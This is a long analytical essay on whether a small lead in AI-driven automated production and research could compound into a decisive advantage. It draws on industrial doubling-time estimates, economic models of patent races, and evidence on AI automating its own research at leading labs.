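Robots have helped build robots for decades. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, became famous in the early 2000s for a plant near Mount Fuji where its robots assembled about 50 new ones a day and could run unattended for weeks. Fanuc makes its own motors and controllers, but it buys chips, bearings, metals and many of the precision gears for the joints. The plant automated assembly, a late step in the chain. People still designed the robots and installed and repaired the production lines.

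General-purpose robots are at a much earlier stage. According to Davidson and Hadshar (2025), manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by then, mostly social or companion robots rather than factory workers. Their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, estimates that each cost $30,000 to $150,000 at the time. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) expects them to cost tens of thousands of dollars each once factories make as many of them as cars, because the two use similar parts (metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors).

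Many of those parts come from China, which makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, an essential part of most compact, powerful motors. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The United States and its allies therefore have a gap in robots, as China does in chips. The gap in robots is probably easier to close, because engineers outside China know how to make magnets and motors and mainly lack the plants to make them cheaply.

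### How fast could an automated economy double?

Davidson and Hadshar tried to estimate how long machines would take to double in number with present physical technology if AI could direct them cheaply and as well as people direct their own bodies. They call their work a rough research note.

Davidson and Hadshar's main method compares the value factories produce each year with the value of their buildings and machines. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines, so they would need about two years to produce as much as they own. This figure leaves out the cost of human labour, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories around the clock to make up for it. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, though building factories quickly would cost extra. Their final estimate is a year or less.

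The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. But that price is based on the robot maker's factories wearing out over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double every year, so does the number of factories, and the price of each robot must cover far more of their cost. This raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human staff bring it back down to about one.

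One appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years" for initial doubling times. For comparison, the number of factory robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. Experience with other products suggests that the number of machines would have to double between one and five times before they became cheap enough for the doubling time to halve. If each halving takes three doublings and the first doubling lasts a year, nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take a little over five years. Davidson and Hadshar think that doubling could eventually take only days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that matter can copy itself that fast, but they don't have to build heavy industry such as steelworks to reproduce, as machines would.

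Their main method covers only manufacturing. A self-copying economy would also have to double the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers rely on, and replace whatever wears out. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tried to account for all of this. He used American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the equipment they own. He then used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries together could expand.

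With a single industry, the calculation fits on one line. Let *a* be the materials and energy used up for each dollar of output, *b* the equipment needed to produce a dollar of output a year, and *d* the share of equipment that wears out each year. If the industry reinvests everything, it grows at a yearly rate of

(1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*.

With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the rate is 0.73 and the industry doubles in about 11 months.

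Binder's estimate of the doubling time for the whole economy is also about a year. It rises to less than two years when he includes construction time, and an economy that reinvests only half its output would double every 20 months. Switching from fossil fuels to solar and nuclear power would bring the figure closer to two years. In a more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he allows production methods to change and gets a doubling time of four to eight months.

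These figures describe an economy that has already automated everything. Binder expects total production in today's economy to take several years to double, because there are few robots and few machine tools to make more of them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* questioned whether four hours of battery storage would make solar power reliable, and whether there is enough oil for an economy ten times as large. Binder accepts that cheap oil would run out after a few doublings. He thinks other minerals would last much longer, and that even large increases in mining costs would matter little because mining is only about 1% of output.

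*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, criticises earlier forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. Those forecasts draw on a type of growth model that, in its simplest form, has no diminishing returns to adding machines. Binder's calculation has the same property, because doubling the number of every machine always doubles output, though he starts from measured industries. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he expects workers freed by automation to move to the tasks that resist it, so if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But some of those tasks, such as tuning an EUV machine, may be hard to learn.

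The most damaging criticism for a race between countries is that the calculation assumes full closure. It estimates how fast a complete set of industries could copy itself, whether or not any one country has the complete set. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports similar growth rates for other rich countries, none of which has a complete chip industry. The tables list an American chip plant as a buyer of machinery, and the calculation assumes that American industry could supply that machinery in any amount. If ASML could expand by only 20% a year, American chip production could not double every year for long, however many robots the country had. An estimated doubling time of one year therefore fits the world economy, or a very large bloc, better than a single state.

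### Firms, countries and blocs

No statistics measure closure for a whole production chain, so any figure is a judgement. The Chinese carmaker BYD is near the upper end for a large firm. The bank UBS took one of its cars apart in 2023 and estimated that BYD had made about three quarters of the parts. BYD still buys steel, chemicals, electricity and most of its factory equipment, and counting those would probably bring its closure below half. AI companies have far lower closure, since they buy nearly all their chips and power. An AI company could raise its closure by acquiring suppliers, but if it bought ASML, it would still depend on ASML's own suppliers, such as Zeiss and Trumpf.

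For countries, the nearest measure of closure is the share of foreign inputs in their exports. OECD figures from around 2018 put this at about a tenth for the United States and a sixth for China, which would suggest closures of roughly 90% and 83%. Either country could plausibly reach 95% within a decade if it accepted higher prices. The last few per cent would include some of the hardest things to make, which for China still include the machines used to make the best AI chips. Full closure for one country at today's level of technology looks unlikely before the 2030s, unless AI proves very good at replacing factory experience.

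A bloc of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan already contains almost the whole chip supply chain. Its closure is probably above 95%, and the bloc could bring that close to 100% in several years by building plants for magnets, batteries and refined minerals. But none of the bloc's many governments and thousands of firms controls the whole chain or can keep an improvement to itself, as the owner of a molecular factory could. ASML, for example, sells its machines to Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

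## Does a small lead grow when rivals start out level?

Suppose two rivals both reach full closure, so neither has to buy anything from the other. Suppose also that neither can copy the other's discoveries, and that one is slightly ahead. Whether its lead grows depends partly on the arithmetic of growth, which would apply even if the rivals ignored each other, and partly on how each responds to learning that it is ahead or behind.

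### A follower on the leader's path

If the rivals differ only in when they started, the follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay. A follower who is six months behind today will still be six months behind in ten years, however fast both progress. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is the factor by which the leader grew in the last six months. This ratio rises if the percentage growth rate rises, stays the same if the rate is constant, and falls if the rate falls.

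For steady growth the ratio is again 2 to the power *L*/*T* (the lead divided by the doubling time), which gives these values for a lead of one week:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| year | 1.013 |
| month | 1.17 |
| week | 2 |
| day | 128 |

Davidson's essay for Forethought illustrates steady growth with the American economy, which is about eight times as large as the British one. If both double about every 30 years, the American economy will stay eight times as large. Britain is three doublings, or about 90 years, behind.

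Davidson also imagines a company that has the world's only advanced AI for nine months. It starts with $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the value of the company's machines and buildings doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If doubling took a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would end with about $1.7 trillion. He would bet against monthly doubling that early. He later added that the company's AI might be much more capable than he had assumed, which would make the scenario more plausible.

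In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he thinks leads in technology rarely matter much. He points out that nobody won a lasting advantage from being first with electricity, cars or computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI. He makes an exception for very fast self-improvement, in which a rival six months ahead one evening might have fusion power and starships by the next morning. The table supports both parts of his view, since a lead that hardly matters when capability doubles every year could be overwhelming if it doubled every day. However, he doubts that AI will improve that fast while computing power remains scarce.

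### When growth speeds up

For self-reinforcing growth, Davidson uses the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years and *k* is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also grows twice as fast. The table follows two economies that start 10% apart. With *k* at 0.02, the smaller one begins by growing at 2% a year.

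| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.96 | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 1.29 |
| 40 | 9.17 | 5.00 | 1.83 |
| 45 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The follower is about four and a half years behind in every row. For the first 30 years the ratio rises so slowly that observers might well think the race is stable. The formula breaks down soon after the last row because it makes the leader's output infinite after 45.5 years, so the final rows show the direction of change and aren't a forecast.

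The ratio rises here because each economy's growth depends on its own size, but other factors can also affect growth. One reader who replied to Forethought on LessWrong argued that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if AI began improving itself there first, given a head start of years or perhaps only months. If other economies don't grow, a nation with 1% of world output needs between six and seven doublings to match their combined output. That would take less than seven months at one doubling a month, but almost seven years at one a year. A head start of a few months is therefore enough only if factories, as well as software, can double in weeks.

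### Where the first difference comes from

Rivals who start exactly level stay level in these formulas, but real rivals would drift apart because discoveries depend partly on luck. Suppose each of two rivals makes ten discoveries a year on average, and each discovery raises its capability by 5%. After a year, one will typically be four or five discoveries ahead, which makes it about 1.24 times as capable as the other. After four years, the typical difference is nine discoveries and the ratio is about 1.55. Luck alone separates them slowly, because the typical gap in discoveries only doubles when the elapsed time quadruples, and the rival behind is as likely as the one ahead to have the better year next.

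When success makes further success more likely, early luck has lasting effects. Mathematicians illustrate this with an urn that holds one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each colour stands for a rival whose chance of making the next discovery is proportional to the number it has already made. The shares eventually settle down, but every possible split is equally likely, so in half of all trials one colour ends up with more than three times as many balls as the other. The first few draws largely determine the outcome. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the final split is typically no more lopsided than about 53.5 to 46.5.

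Chance therefore matters most when progress comes from a few large insights, which is how Yudkowsky expected AI to progress. The outcome also depends on how strong the feedback is. If a colour's chance of being drawn rises with the square of its number of balls, one colour eventually gets every new ball, but if it rises only with the square root, the shares drift back towards half each.

The AI risk researchers Shulman and Armstrong used the history of nuclear weapons to gauge how large the gaps between competing states might be. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so each was three to eight years behind the one before. These dates are only a rough guide, because the countries did not start level and the Soviet Union had spies in the American project. A four-year lead would make the leader 16 times as capable as its rival if capability doubled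 every year, and more than 65,000 times as capable if it doubled every three months. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that a state only months behind in a race of self-improving AI could be many generations of technology behind. Their mathematical model includes random variation in how long each project takes.

### Fifty minutes ahead

Yudkowsky's example of a race between equals again uses uploads that run at 10,000 times human speed. One state finds a way to make its uploads think 50% faster, and no rival has the improvement for 50 minutes. In that time the uploads would have done 347 days of work at their old speed, but now they do about 520. The state gains almost half a year of research on its rivals, and Yudkowsky supposes that its uploads use the time to find two more improvements of 50%.

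When the rivals get the first improvement, they run at 1.5 times the original speed, while the leader runs at 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times. In the next 50 weeks the leader does 3.2 years of research and each rival does 1.4. A lead that began with one idea has become a more than twofold difference in research output.

The outcome in this example depends on how much research each further improvement takes. Suppose the first takes a year of work at the original speed, or about 53 minutes of clock time. If every later one also takes a year of work, the uploads find each in two thirds of the time the last one took, and the ratio between the rivals keeps rising. If each takes 50% more work than the one before, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra work, so a new improvement arrives every 53 minutes and the leader stays about one improvement ahead. If each takes twice as much work as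 the one before, the intervals lengthen by a third every time, and a 50-minute lead is soon only a small part of the time needed for one improvement.

Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate for American research which implies that each 50% gain in productivity needs about 3.5 times as much research as the one before. At that rate, Yudkowsky's race would be stable. But the estimate covers a whole economy, and nobody knows whether software for uploads would run out of easy improvements as quickly. The estimate also doesn't account for the leader possibly building more computers as well as making its uploads faster.

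Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar dividing line for AI research. He compares how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, *g*, with how quickly further progress becomes harder, *σ*. If gains take effect at once, a small deviation *ξ* from the expected path changes at the rate

d*ξ*/d*t* = *v*(*g* − *σ*)*ξ*,

where *v* is the speed of progress. Two rivals on nearly the same path differ by such a deviation. As Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, the equation describes the ratio between them. The gap grows if *g*/*σ* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, the same threshold as for Yudkowsky's *k*. More money or more computers would raise *v*. In this model that makes a gap grow or shrink faster, but it can't turn a stable race into an unstable one.

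Automated production could matter more by shortening the delay between making an improvement and using it. In Burtsev's model, a small gap cannot grow by more than a factor of *g*/*σ* per delay, however fast the research. If *g*/*σ* is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, a 1% lead takes at least five years to become twofold. With a one-month delay, it could take under eleven months.

Burtsev also simulates three laboratories that share little with one another, and their capabilities gradually diverge. But he gives the leading laboratory a stronger feedback loop from the start, so the simulation does not show that equal laboratories would diverge. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has yet measured *g* or *σ* for AI research.

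### If there is a ceiling

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected in 2008 that if intelligence has any upper limit, a 30-minute head start would only mean reaching it 30 minutes earlier. Suppose two rivals, one a year ahead of the other, each double their capability every year at first, then slow down smoothly as they approach the same limit. The leader starts with about twice the follower's capability, but has only 1.33 times as much when the follower is halfway to the limit and 1.05 times as much when the follower reaches 90% of it.

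Burtsev's model behaves the same way. The difficulty of progress grows without limit near the ceiling, so the feedback eventually becomes too weak to widen a gap. A new scientific idea could raise the ceiling and start another period of self-reinforcing growth. A race might therefore alternate between stable and unstable periods, and whoever finds the new idea would gain a new lead.

Different technologies may reach their limits at different times. AI software might approach its limit while factories are still doubling every year. If the leader reaches the software limit six months before its rival and only then starts to expand its factories, the six months give it 1.4 times as many factories as its rival, even if they gave it a much larger lead in software. A leader that had spent the time building robots would keep more of its advantage.

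Davidson accepts that other countries would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, but he thinks the leader could first make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Most of the sun's energy is one such resource, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. If a country that produced 90% of the world's output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, it would still have 90% after other countries had learned to build the same machines. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 60% of the energy.

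### Why a laggard might give up

Real competitors watch each other and adjust their efforts. Economists have studied this since about 1980, mainly using models of firms that compete for a patent. In many early models, a firm's past research had no effect on its present chance of success, so no firm could get ahead and all of them competed until one made the discovery.

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm alone would make a profit, but two that both carried on to the end would each expect a loss. Both can do research at only one speed, and a firm that stops can't come back. Under these conditions, the firm that starts second gives up immediately, even if it starts only a day later.

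A tiny lead becomes a monopoly because both firms can foresee what would happen late in the race. If both kept going, the firm that started first would also be the first to have enough experience to prefer staying in whatever the other did. From then on, the second firm could expect only losses. It therefore has no reason to begin, even though it would have had almost an even chance of making the discovery.

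The result changes if the follower can jump ahead. In a second version, firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final design. The follower may get lucky and make that invention first, and the former leader may then give up. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower quits at once, stays in until a certain date, or quits only if the leader makes the preliminary invention early enough.

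A third version removes luck from the research, but each firm learns what its rival did in a month only when that month is over. Each month a firm can advance one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the prize is worth 100, advancing one step in a month costs 4 and advancing two costs 9. Two firms that each have six steps left will both advance two steps a month for three months. Each has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 50 − 27 = 23. If one of them has only five steps left, it can expect to gain at least 73 and the other nothing.

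A firm one step behind sometimes tries to catch up by working faster and sometimes quits, which keeps the leader from slowing down completely. A firm two steps behind always quits, and the leader then finishes at the slower, cheaper pace. The more often the firms can observe each other, the closer the follower has to be to stay in the race. As the delay between observations shrinks to nothing, even the smallest lead is again enough to make the follower quit.

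### Who works harder?

Other models cover races in which both rivals stay in. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied two players competing for a prize they can't divide. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise the rival affects its behaviour only in the first stage. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress, so the player who starts closer to the finish doesn't always win.

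Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added chance to technological progress. Their main model resembles a tug-of-war, in which only the distance between the competitors counts. The leader works harder than the follower, so the gap tends to widen, but both work harder as it narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race. The leader does more intensive research than the follower, and both firms step up their efforts if the follower catches up.

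A leader doesn't always have the stronger incentive to work. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that competition tends to move in the direction in which the two firms' combined payoffs are larger. Suppose, for example, that level firms earn 3 each, while a leader earns 10 and a laggard 1. A firm gains 7 by moving from level to ahead, and a laggard gains only 2 by drawing level, so the firm in front has more reason to work. Combined profits are also higher with a gap (11 against 6). If level firms earned 6 each, moving ahead would gain a firm 4 and drawing level would gain a laggard 5. Combined profits would be higher without a gap (12 against 11), so the gap would tend to close.

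The cost of effort also affects the result. For example, if both firms can make less effort when the gap is wide, the savings make a wide gap more attractive to them. Budd and colleagues found by simulation that expectations can even outweigh all the other influences, so that the laggard works harder than the leader even when those influences favour the leader. Whether the gap tends to widen or narrow therefore varies by industry.

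Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, reached a related result but assumed that laggards automatically pick up older technology, so nobody gets more than one step ahead. In their model, tougher competition makes level firms innovate more, because each wants to get ahead of the other, but it discourages laggards, who would earn little by catching up. In their data on British firms, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The one-step limit doesn't apply to rivals who can't copy at all, so the model is more useful for understanding how hard level rivals compete than how far apart they can drift.

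### What automated production would change

All of these models describe races for a commercial prize, and automated production would change several of their assumptions. In the simplest model of 1983, a follower gives up because two firms can't both profit from the race. If machines made research cheap, or the prize grew to include a large part of the economy, both might profit from staying in, in which case a small lead would not drive the follower out.

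Faster cascades would also make it harder for the follower to catch up. In the race with steps, firms can choose from the same speeds whatever their position. But if the leader's better tools let it take two steps a month at its slow, cheap pace, a follower running as fast as possible would never gain on it. The chance to jump ahead, which kept the follower in the race, would mostly disappear.

How quickly rivals learn about each other would also matter more. Suppose a step took a day instead of a month, but intelligence about the other side still arrived monthly. Thirty steps could pass between reports, so a rival who appeared two steps behind might be well ahead. Automated production could thus make it harder to tell who is behind, as well as harder to catch up. In the 1983 model, uncertainty about who is ahead gives a laggard more reason to continue and a leader less reason to slow down.

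States are less free to give up than firms. A company that abandons a patent race can make something else, whereas a state may fear for its survival if its rival wins. In the numerical example, suppose that a state that falls behind gets −20 instead of 1, while a leader still gets 10 and level rivals get 3 each. The laggard now gains 23 by drawing level, more than three times the 7 that a level state gains by moving ahead. After the United States built the first atomic bomb, the Soviet Union kept working on its own and tested it four years later. A security race between states is therefore less likely than a patent race to end with the laggard giving up early, though a laggard that tries harder will still fall further behind if the leader's advantage compounds fast enough.

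Recent models of AI races tend to cover either compounding progress or strategic choice. The laboratories in Burtsev's model improve through feedback, but they never decide whether to speed up, slow down or quit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also includes compounding. The follower starts six months behind, and both rivals' research becomes more productive as their capability rises. The paper measures a lead by how many months the leader could stop work and remain ahead. For identical rivals who can't copy each other, that is the lead in time, and a follower with fewer researchers or computers would need longer to catch up. In the model, copying largely determines how long catching up takes.

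*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium, but takes the size of the leader's advantage as given. The leader's chance of winning rises with this advantage along an S-shaped logistic curve, which is flatter when the technology is more uncertain. On the standard form of the curve, an advantage as large as the uncertainty gives a 73% chance of winning, and one five times as large gives over 99%. With no uncertainty, even the smallest advantage guarantees a win. This resembles the 1983 result, but the model assumes it instead of deriving it from the rivals' decisions.

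Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, returned to the subject in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). It models two AI firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a common maximum. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

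Where the firms hold back, a small lead can shrink. The follower always develops at full speed, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then waits for its rival or safety research to catch up. But this model gives both firms the same maximum speed of development, so being ahead doesn't make the leader faster. If it did, the leader would give up a larger advantage by waiting, and restraint would probably be harder to maintain.

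Secrecy makes restraint harder even without compounding. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time until they deploy it. The longer progress stays hidden, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival can respond, and the more it gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise studies AI rivals who find out that the other has stopped only after a delay. If automated production let firms advance further during the same delay, the temptation to break a slowdown would grow even if firms got no better at hiding their progress.

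## What does the automation of AI research show so far?

AI comes closer than any other technology today to doing part of its own research. The leading companies use their models to write code, run experiments and check results as they develop the next ones. If automating the research chain makes races less stable, the leading developer's advantage should have grown as AI took over more of the work. By late 2026, AI was doing far more of the work, and at least one company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but a different company still took the lead every few months.

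### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed measure is the R&D Automation Index from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

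Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The index also doesn't measure how fast the work goes, only who does it. A team whose AI leads a quarter of its tasks may still spend most of its time waiting for the other three quarters.

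Measures of code output have risen even more steeply. According to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added in September 2026. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But AI can easily produce long programs, and companies write such filings partly to attract investors.

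OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

Tests of AI's research skills have given mixed results. In 2024, models given the code and data behind a published paper could reproduce its results about 20% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models had practically mastered that test fifteen months later. Original research appears to be harder. Trehan and Chopra's study of four attempts at autonomous research, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out, though four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate. In tests that AI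 companies reported for their own models, AI generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but it solved few complex debugging problems. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### Is Anthropic moving faster?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its pace of progress had not doubled in a sustained way. In November METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's pace was about twice its earlier level. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on staffing, computing and models, including some that Anthropic had not released, and had interviewed about 15 employees.

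METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

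The size of the speed-up is much less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. This drop could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, as one would expect in an unstable race, but the assessment covered only Anthropic, so the comparison presumably lacks its rivals' unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

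Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole could be working only about twice as fast, because its slowest tasks limit its pace.

Outsiders can hardly check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The acceleration is also hard to see in the models that customers can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a steady pace apart from a single jump in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview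 arrived. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this jump came largely from more or better initial training and might be temporary. METR saw Anthropic's computing data and rejected more computing as the explanation for the acceleration as a whole, but it could still explain the jump in that one model.

### Does the speed-up feed itself?

A company can double its pace without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as progress that keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no more people or computers. They tried to work out how strong the feedback would have to be to cause one. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than AI improved at finding them.

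Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *s* > 1.

Here *r* is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The second factor, *e*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index. Finally, *s* is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold.

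Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They set *s* at 6.5, based on how scores have risen with training compute. With these values, the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

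To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if their research as a whole had sped up fourfold, the gain would be only about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

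At 9% per point, the loop has a strength of about 0.6. This strength plays the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*. If the numbers of people and computers keep growing at a steady rate, the feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *k*), so a strength of 0.5 is enough to double it. METR's finding is therefore compatible with feedback well below the threshold, but also with stronger feedback, since the pace may still be rising.

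Different estimates could easily change the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be more than enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than the model assumes, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

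The polls at Anthropic are no more conclusive. In October, employees reported being 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. Their reported productivity rose by about 7% per point if the newer model scores ten points higher than Mythos 5, but by about 15% per point, right at the threshold, if it scores only five points higher.

As in Burtsev's model, a small lead over an equally well-equipped rival would shrink below the threshold and grow above it. But rivals may not stay equally equipped, because Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computers and data. According to Rai, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. The company told investors that using Claude internally would further strengthen its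 "leadership position". The 15% threshold doesn't account for this revenue loop, partly because the loop works more slowly.

The feedback may also be strong for only a short time. If a program already runs at half the theoretical maximum speed of its chips, AI can at most double its speed. AI might keep finding better algorithms that help only in larger training runs. A company would then have to wait for more chips, which it buys from others.

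### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, also tracks which model has the highest score. GPT-4 held first place for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4, at just over three months. Companies sometimes overtake their own models, so the lead passes between companies less often. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4.

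Voters on the Arena website, who compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, also see little difference between the leading companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that only 22 points separated Anthropic in first place from OpenAI in fourth in March 2026. With a gap that size, voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was 79 points behind Anthropic, so voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time.

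Frequent changes in which company has the best public model are evidence against a runaway leader, but they do not prove that the companies are equally advanced. Suppose company A's laboratory is always two months ahead of company B's, and A releases models in January and July. In May, B releases a model as good as the one A had in March. B's model is better than A's January release, so B leads the public ranking until July, although its laboratory has always been behind A's. If the companies released models more often, the public lead would change more often even with the same gap between the laboratories.

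Other comparisons show longer lags. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from about three in its earlier estimate. On Arena, the best closed model's advantage over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

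Open-weight models have fallen somewhat further behind the leading closed models as automation has increased, while the leading closed models remain close together. Automated research may have contributed to this, but so may a shortage of chips among developers of open models. The one-month change in the average lag is also small compared with the variation in the lag of Chinese models.

### The same lag, a wider gap

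A lag that stays at seven months can become a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Since then it has gained about 15 points a year, up from roughly 8. The table shows the gap that a seven-month lag produces at these two rates, and the gap it would produce if the whole frontier doubled its recent pace.

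| Points gained per year | Gap after a seven-month lag | Equivalent advantage in computing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 points | 2 times |
| 15 | 9 points | 4 times |
| 30 | 18 points | 15 times |

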